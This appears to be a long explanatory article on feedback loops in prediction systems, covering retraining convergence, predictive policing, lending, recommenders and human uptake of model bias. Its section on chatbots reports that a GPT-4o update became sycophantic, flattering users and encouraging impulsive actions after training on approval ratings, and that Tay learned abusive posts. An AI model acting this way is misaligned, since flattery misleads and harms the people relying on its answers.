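Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, γ, as the model changes. Each set of data then has one best model, and the loss rises quickly on either side of it. Joint smoothness means that if the model or a case moves by some distance, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that distance.

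The proof combines these limits. If the model in use moves by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε, and the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and they end up at the same point. For squared loss in the price example, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. This is why retraining converged with ε at 0.5 but not at 1.1.

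Retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. If the loss is a straight line, and so has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the permitted range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The theorem's conditions together guarantee that retraining settles down, but a system that breaks one of them may still do so.

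Sudden responses to forecasts can also prevent them from settling. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 when it is higher. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the next forecast is 1, which produces an outcome of 0. No stable forecast exists. Traffic predictions could behave similarly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends a small road as the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers take it that it becomes congested and the prediction fails.

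### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining may converge to a bad model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In a simple version, θ can be any number from −10 to 10, the outcome z is always 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here γ and β are both 1, so ε = 0.8 is low enough for retraining to converge. The loss can be negative, and lower is better.

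| Model in use (θ) | Outcome it produces | Loss | Model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | −30 | 8 |
| 8 | 6.4 | −19.2 | 6.4 |
| 6.4 | 5.12 | −12.3 | 5.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round of retraining looks like an improvement. On the data that the first model produced, switching from 10 to 8 lowers the loss from −30 to −32. But once the new model is in use, the outcome drops to 6.4 and the loss rises to −19.2. The developer chooses the best available model for the data at every step and ends up at 0, the worst permitted model.

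In this problem, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models must lie within a certain distance of each other, but here that distance is 16, which rules out nothing because every permitted model is within 10 of 0. Miller and colleagues designed the problem to make this point, and its loss is not an ordinary measure of prediction error, so the example does not show how often retraining ends badly in practice.

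They also proposed an alternative to retraining: estimate how the data respond to different models, then choose a model that allows for the response. This takes more information than retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, the developer has to know how every other model would do on the data that model would produce. A lender might have to try several models on real applicants to find out.

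### What later work has relaxed

The conditions for convergence are strict, and some difficulties outside them are unavoidable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof that when ε is above γ/β, finding even one stable model can be so hard that no efficient method is known.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models. The developer keeps the models from many rounds of training and picks one at random for each use. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced. A training method has "no regret" if its average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that such a method produces a nearly stable mixture, however the models change the data.

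Suppose the developer of the forecast with no stable value retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the next forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and they approach 0.5. About half the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, so no other fixed forecast would do better on the accumulated data. If the developer had retrained on only the latest outcome, the forecast would have kept switching between 0 and 1, with the largest possible error each time.

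The result also covers cases where several organisations' predictions affect the same data, and cases where the data depend on all the models used so far. The original theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is used, which is doubtful in lending because a default stays on a borrower's record. A stable mixture can still have a high performative risk, for the same reason that a stable model can. Picking models at random also means two identical applicants could get different decisions.

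### Accurate and harmful predictions in medicine

A prediction can make itself come true in a way that harms people and makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

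Suppose that half the patients have each type of tumour. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 per cent of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without it, the figures are 70 and 20 per cent. The new policy therefore reduces overall survival from 55 to 45 per cent.

A common measure of a model's accuracy is the chance that it rates a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the measure rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups now differ more. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised it by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

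Another check, calibration, would reveal the change. If a model is calibrated, 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival will survive. Under the new policy only 20 per cent of them do. If the hospital retrains the model, however, it will predict 20 per cent, and the same patients will still go without treatment. The retrained model is therefore calibrated and performatively stable, but still harmful. Its average squared error is also lower than the original model's was before the policy changed (0.185 compared with 0.225), because the deaths have become easier to predict. A low performative risk therefore does not prove that a model benefits anyone.

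A helpful model can look worse after deployment. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the predicted risks will seem too high. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome.

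Their proofs cover a simple case, with two types of patient and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. The proofs do not show how many real models cause this kind of harm. To find out whether a model helps, the researchers recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen carers access to it and compares patients' outcomes.

### How strongly people respond

The convergence theorem is useful in practice only if a developer knows something about ε, and few people seem to have measured ε in working systems. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, the borrowers' records were real, but the researchers chose ε and the formula by which borrowers changed their records. A lender that uses one model at a time sees only the data that this model produces. If the data change when the lender switches models, a recession or a new competitor may be the cause.

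Wisconsin's public schools use predictions to find pupils who may not graduate, so that staff can help them. Farina and Perdomo cite a study that found a sudden jump in the likelihood of graduating at the cut-off for help. They argue that such jumps break the earlier theorems' assumption of a smooth response. But the data as a whole may still change smoothly if pupils' scores are well spread out, because a slight change to the model would then move only a few pupils across the cut-off.

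A trial that compares two models can show only that ε is at least a certain size. The theorem requires ε to be below γ/β for every pair of models the developer might use, including untried ones, so even a good experiment could not establish that ε is low enough.

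## Learning only from the places and people a system selects

Police learn about some crimes from victims and witnesses, and about others only because an officer was there. When software uses police records to decide where officers patrol, and those patrols add new records, the software partly creates its own data. Pagan and colleagues call this a model loop. Predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will occur, is the best-studied example.

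The Markup (2021) describes PredPol as reportedly the most widely used program of this kind. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and tells officers to patrol those with the highest forecasts. Its formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + the sum of θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over past incidents

Here λ(t) is the forecast rate of crime in a box at time t, μ is the box's normal rate, and tᵢ is the time of a past incident. Each incident raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, half the increase is gone after about a week. The program uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, not anyone's race. But a new record raises a box's forecast in the same way whether the box had more crime or just more officers.

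### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined how far police records differ from crime by comparing drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use that did not come from the police. It used a national health survey to estimate the number of drug users in each part of the city. The estimates were fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

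Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm mostly flagged places that already had too many records relative to estimated drug use. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

So far the model had only reproduced the bias in its data. To simulate a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places then widened over the year. Because the researchers assumed this increase, the simulation cannot show whether real officers find more crime in targeted places.

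Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that drug crime was useful because an independent survey existed, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, often a private, indoor offence. The argument about the loop does not depend on the survey, because extra discoveries in targeted places would make the records unrepresentative even if they were representative at first. Motherboard reported that Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing, so the simulation does not describe a system in use.

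### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. They imagined one officer, two areas and an urn that holds a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, which happens with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

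Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and 60 per cent of the balls are red. The officer goes to A on 60 per cent of days, so on average 60 per cent of the new balls are red too. The new records support the existing split, whatever it is. Chance moves the share of red balls at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles.

Ensign and colleagues cite a proof that the final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share will usually be within three percentage points of 62 per cent, even though the two areas have equal crime. An officer who chose areas by tossing a fair coin would eventually discover that crime was equal in both.

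When the crime rates differ, the chance that the next ball added is black is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the current numbers of red and black balls. Suppose the counts are equal, λ_A is 10 per cent and λ_B is 11 per cent. The next ball added is black with probability 0.11/0.21, or 52.4 per cent, which is also B's correct share of patrols. But once 52.4 per cent of the balls are black, the probability rises to 54.8 per cent, and when the black share reaches 54.8 per cent it rises to 57.1. As long as the urn contains both colours, black is more common among the new balls than among the old ones. The black share therefore keeps drifting upwards, and in the long run all patrols go to B because of a difference of one percentage point.

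This result gives the end point but not the speed, and the process is extremely slow when the rates are so similar. If the urn starts with many balls of each colour in equal numbers, B's count typically has to grow about 30-billion-fold before B gets 90 per cent of patrols. Discarding old records speeds this up, because new records then replace old ones instead of adding to an ever larger total. PredPol also discards old records, because it trains on a limited period.

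When Ensign and colleagues applied the urn to Oakland, they added forgetting by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. They started with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two areas with the most records. They took the true crime rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, from the drug-use estimates, so the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100 per cent. The same happened when they replaced the second area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven past incidents, although the first area's correct share was then 61 per cent.

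### Why residents' reports help

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Their reports keep adding records for an area that has lost patrols, so its share of patrols cannot fall to zero. But patrols still add extra records wherever they go, so the busier area gets too many patrols.

Suppose reports and officers' discoveries both match true crime and have equal weight, and the first Oakland area receives a share x of patrols. Its records grow in proportion to 3.69 × (1 + x), where the 1 represents reports and the x represents discoveries. The other area's records grow in proportion to 2.82 × (2 − x). The split is stable when the first area's share of new records equals x, which happens when x is about 60 per cent. The table gives the stable share for other weights.

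| Weight given to residents' reports | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

With equal weights, the error is only about three percentage points, far from a runaway loop. But Ensign and colleagues found that in simulation PredPol itself still seemed vulnerable to one, even with many reports from residents.

Crime reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, victims in some districts were less likely to report crimes, and the models predicted fewer hotspots there regardless of how much crime occurred. The simulation did not include patrols, so the bias came entirely from the reports.

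### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard more of the records from places that officers visit more often. Before adding a ball, the officer draws another one from the urn and adds the new ball only if the two colours differ. If a share x of the balls is red, the expected additions are

red: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

black: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both contain x(1 − x), so the new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current split.

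For example, suppose officers spend 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and find one crime on 10 per cent of the days in each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, leaving nine from each.

Survey statisticians solve the same problem by weighting each observation by one divided by its chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Here the 90 records from A count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the ten from B as 10/0.1 = 100. Weighting keeps all the data, whereas discarding threw away 82 of the 100 records. But the few records from a rarely visited area count heavily, so chance can distort the estimate. Neither method provides any information about an area that officers never visit.

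The correction changes only the input data, so it can be applied without access to the forecasting program's internals. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in simulated years, retraining the program each day on data from the previous 180 days. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the correct split. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around it.

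The correction assumes that recorded incidents track true crime, so that an officer who visits an area with twice as much crime records twice as many incidents. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers in A make arrests for minor offences that officers in B ignore, and so record twice as many incidents per visit. The corrected urn will send two-thirds of patrols to A, because it adjusts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that if recorded incidents did not track true crime, runaway feedback would remain a problem and their solution might no longer work.

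The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on how much crime occurs. Police patrol partly to deter crime, and if they succeed, recorded crime in an area may fall after officers arrive.

### Evidence from working police forces

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 boxes each day. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had picked the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

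*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Arrests inside the boxes were 68 to 104 per cent higher when the algorithm chose the boxes, but those boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, and lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

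This is good evidence that, at least across whole divisions, the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' choices did. The evidence is weaker for the boxes themselves, where there were few arrests. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's, but the trial was too small to tell whether this gap was due to chance. The analysis did not cover stops that ended without an arrest, and it could not show whether the analysts' choices were fair. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders conducted the research.

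The trial was also a poor test for a runaway loop. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars instead of arrests, and these reports mostly come from victims. Semsar and colleagues add that the analysis did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use.

The Markup examined 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to 2021 and left exposed online. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods with no predictions or fewer than the median. Most Black residents lived in such neighbourhoods in only four places. The neighbourhoods with the most predictions also tended to have more low-income households.

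According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found a version of the algorithm that would spread patrols more evenly between ethnic groups in Indianapolis, with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive said it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Patrols can be both a burden and a service, so equal patrols are not obviously fair if crime rates differ between neighbourhoods.

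Eleven police departments gave The Markup enough data to compare arrests with predictions. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. That is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, but almost no department would say whether its officers had followed the predictions.

The closest field test of the loop is a natural experiment in Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). In November 2019, an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes it sent to officers. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare crime in those boxes when officers received them and when they did not, after adjusting for differences in recent crime.

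| Recorded incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about gunfire | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 (weaker evidence) |

The feedback loop could therefore either reinforce or correct itself. PredPol used most of the serious crimes in this table to make its forecasts, so a drop in those crimes would lower a box's forecast and move patrols elsewhere. It also used calls about gunfire, and an increase in those would bring officers back, but the drop in serious crime was about five times as large as the increase in gunfire calls. The overall feedback in this city was probably self-correcting. PredPol did not use traffic incidents. If a police force did use them, or other minor offences that officers find mainly by being present, the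 loop would be more likely to reinforce itself.

Jabri also found unequal effects on arrests. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. An algorithm can therefore increase inequality in arrests even without a runaway feedback loop.

Nobody appears to have measured a complete runaway feedback loop in a working police force. Jabri measured how patrols affected records, but not whether those records changed later patrols, and had no direct data on where officers went. A full test would follow patrols, records and forecasts over several years and compare them with a measure of crime that did not come from the police.

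Phone data could help with part of this problem by showing where officers spend their time. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tracked nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers allowed for crime-driven demand for policing. The study covered policing in general and did not test whether software caused the disparity.

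Older methods can also create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with ordinary hotspot maps, which police use to send officers where past crimes cluster. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the worse option in a longer simulation. In some settings, the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

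### Police forecasting in 2025 and 2026

British police forces still use predictive tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists West Midlands Police's model for predicting knife crime as a deployed example. In July 2026, *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cited a new map showing more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales, though some of these, such as facial recognition, do not forecast crime.

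Some tools assess people instead of places. Avon and Somerset Police describe one program as mainly a way to visualise trends, but Statewatch reports that the group behind the map says the program calculates a person's risk of committing an offence or becoming a victim. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, an investigation of the same force by Wilding and Burgess, describes a database with records on close to half a million people in Bristol. A similar loop is possible because officers who check on someone more often have more chances to record something about them. Computer Weekly reports that Amnesty International accused British forces of "supercharging racism" with such systems.

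### Applicants who never get a chance

Lenders and employers have more trouble than police learning about the cases they did not select. People in an area without patrols can still report crimes, but an applicant who does not get a loan cannot show whether they would have repaid it. An employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Software already scans CVs and predicts job performance to choose which candidates recruiters consider (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*).

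A lender that is too optimistic about a group usually finds out, because the loans go bad, but a lender that is too pessimistic may never find out. Suppose 20 per cent of a group's borrowers would default, and the lender approves any group with an estimated default rate below 25 per cent. It starts with ten trial loans to the group. There is a 32 per cent chance that three or more of these borrowers default, in which case the estimate is at least 30 per cent and the lender stops. It then gets no more data from the group, so the estimate never changes. With a luckier start, the lender would have continued and the estimate would have approached 20 per cent.

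Inverse-probability weighting can't help with a group that the lender never approves. The remedy is to explore deliberately by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approves 5 per cent of them, each approved applicant counts as 20 in the next round of training. In the example, 100 such loans would produce about 20 defaults, give or take four, and the lender would probably start lending to the group again.

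Exploration can be expensive. When Monedo approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, about 530 more of them went bad than would have if it had chosen borrowers as usual. The lender lost money, and some borrowers were probably left with debts and a damaged credit record. They may not have known that the lender's model would have refused them. Random approval also treats identical applicants differently.

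Not making exploratory loans also harms people who would have repaid, and they never learn that the lender was wrong about them. A lender can limit the harm from exploratory loans by keeping them small or by choosing applicants who only just failed to qualify, though choosing only those applicants reveals little about people further below the threshold.

An employer could offer trial periods, but a candidate might leave a secure job for a trial and then not be kept on. Employers also hire few people and may wait months to see how they perform. If managers' ratings are biased, trying out other candidates will only produce more biased ratings, much as extra patrols don't help if officers record crime unequally.

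For police, exploration would mean sending some patrols to random places. Residents there might be stopped and searched without any local reason, and fewer officers would be available where people were asking for help. Surveying residents about crime is a less intrusive way to gather evidence. A lender may likewise be able to find out how applicants it refused repaid loans from other companies, though only for those another company approved.

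## Loops that run through users' choices and judgements

A recommender system picks the videos, songs or products a person sees. It has much the same problem as a lender, because it learns whether people like an item only if it shows them the item. Their clicks and viewing times become training data for the next version. People are part of this loop because the recommendations may in turn change what they choose.

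### Two equally good videos

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B, and people click on each of them 10 per cent of the time. The site offers each video to 100 people, and by chance A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. A gap of four or more clicks would occur about 40 per cent of the time. The system estimates click rates of 12 and 8 per cent, so from then on it offers only A. As more data arrive, A's estimated rate falls towards 10 per cent. Unless chance pushes it below 8 per cent, the system never offers B again and never corrects its estimate for B.

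B could even be the better video. If its true click rate were 12 per cent, it would get eight or fewer clicks from its first 100 offers about 14 per cent of the time.

A less extreme system might offer the videos in proportion to their past clicks. It would behave like the urn in the policing example, and A's long-run share of offers would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent, even though the videos are equally good. Exploration works better. If the site offers B one time in 20, then after 10,000 more offers it has 500 new observations of B, enough to bring the estimate for B close to 10 per cent. Exploring does much less harm here than it does with loans, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of somebody's time.

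### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Real recommenders rank thousands of items for people with different tastes, so researchers use simulations to study what happens over many rounds of retraining. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) found that the loop made several algorithms favour popular items even more, and that the effect was generally stronger for users from a minority group.

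In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, starting from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They retrained each recommender every month and varied the share of choices that people made from a list of 20 recommendations instead of on their own.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally purchases are spread across items. It is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Three of the eight recommenders also more than doubled the overlap between different customers' purchases. The effects were much milder on Last.fm, where one simple method, which recommends items similar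 to those a person already likes, spread listening more widely.

Each person's choices also became less varied over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but they found it at every level of use, including zero. Part of the narrowing therefore probably comes from how they modelled people's independent choices, which favoured items that were generally popular or that the person had often chosen before.

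### A campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides rare evidence from a working platform, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It promoted them between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen tenth of users, and stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

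The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher, although total use had returned to normal. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos among recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent lower.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn how much they liked them. The reminders revealed this preference, and the system adjusted its recommendations. On this account, the campaign worked as a kind of exploration and, as a side effect, kept people up.

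The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, because the app chose the users at random. The explanation is less certain. Celebrity videos' share of the feed rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than gaming videos' share did. People who had stayed up late for a week may have formed a habit, and if late-night viewers prefer games, the habit alone could have changed their feeds. The data do show that a week-long test of the campaign would have missed much of its effect.

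### What the remedies achieve

The usual remedies are exploration (showing some items the system would not otherwise pick), giving more weight to clicks on rarely shown items, and changing what the system optimises. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) searched for studies that tested such remedies and included retraining. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, and 22 of those were about recommenders.

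Of the 24 studies, 13 measured only performance (such as how often people clicked), four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. A remedy can increase clicks without making recommendations fairer, so the 13 studies that measured only performance can't show whether the bias shrank. The review gives no average effect, and one would be hard to calculate because the studies used so many different measures. It also cites simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. An earlier survey of popularity bias found that 115 of 127 studies never updated the model during the test, so most research would not detect this kind of failure.

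It is also unclear how much bias a remedy should remove. Stoecker and colleagues point out that some items are popular because they are good, and that a loop bringing them to more people is useful.

### Weaker evidence about opinions

Experiments give limited support to the common worry that recommenders make politics more extreme by creating "filter bubbles", in which people are repeatedly shown views they already hold. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws its conclusion from tests on YouTube. Other results are mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term effect on political attitudes, and a 2020 study in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content.

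Both results can be true, because people can see extreme videos without changing their minds. But an effect too small to detect after a few sessions could still matter after years of daily use. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) concludes that researchers don't fully understand how these loops work in the long run.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

Chatbots can learn from users' reactions too. Microsoft's Tay was an early case. In March 2016 hostile Twitter users taught it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

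Nine years later, a chatbot went wrong even though its users were not hostile. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

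OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and training scores each answer by

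reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the frank answer has the higher total when w is 0.1 (0.77 to 0.63), and the flattering answer has the higher total when w is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.65). The ranking changes when w passes one-third, although the quality of each answer stays the same.

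OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, three days after the release.

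The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These depend on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the tests.

Users' approval of an answer differs from its benefit partly because they rate it within seconds but may not know for months whether the advice was good. The answer may also affect people who never rate it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with another person. People still trusted these answers more and preferred them, so their ratings would reward the behaviour that harmed them.

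In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but it still measures approval, and some people never find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a release even when its metrics are good, which addresses the problem more directly. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

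### People who pick up a model's bias

People can also learn a bias from a model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad.

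The researchers trained an image classifier on the answers of 50 people, who had a slight tendency to answer "more sad". Another 50 people then gave their own answer to each set, saw the classifier's answer and could change their minds. The table counts only the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
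| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the classifier | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with it | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six rounds | 61.4% |
| Another group, who saw people's answers instead | 51.5% |

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the people's answers were so unreliable, right only 63 per cent of the time. When the correct answer is hard to learn, a model can gain accuracy by guessing the more common one. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained one copy on random labels, 53 per cent of them "more sad", and it labelled every set "more sad". Another copy, trained on accurate labels with the same slight bias, did not exaggerate it.

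People also trusted the classifier more than they trusted each other. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when another person disagreed. When the researchers described the classifier as a person, participants still picked up some of its bias, but less.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one with random errors and one that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points. The biased algorithm raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small fraction of the algorithm's bias. The accurate algorithm reduced people's typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

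The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38.2 per cent of the time afterwards. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

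### Recruiters who follow a biased system

Employers often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This review can correct a model's bias only if the reviewers judge applicants independently of the model.

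Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the right qualifications, and the researchers discarded any trial in which the participant chose him. Every valid choice therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

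The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the "moderate" bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs. They also tested the same bias in reverse and an extreme version in each direction. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, as estimated by a statistical model.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
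| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
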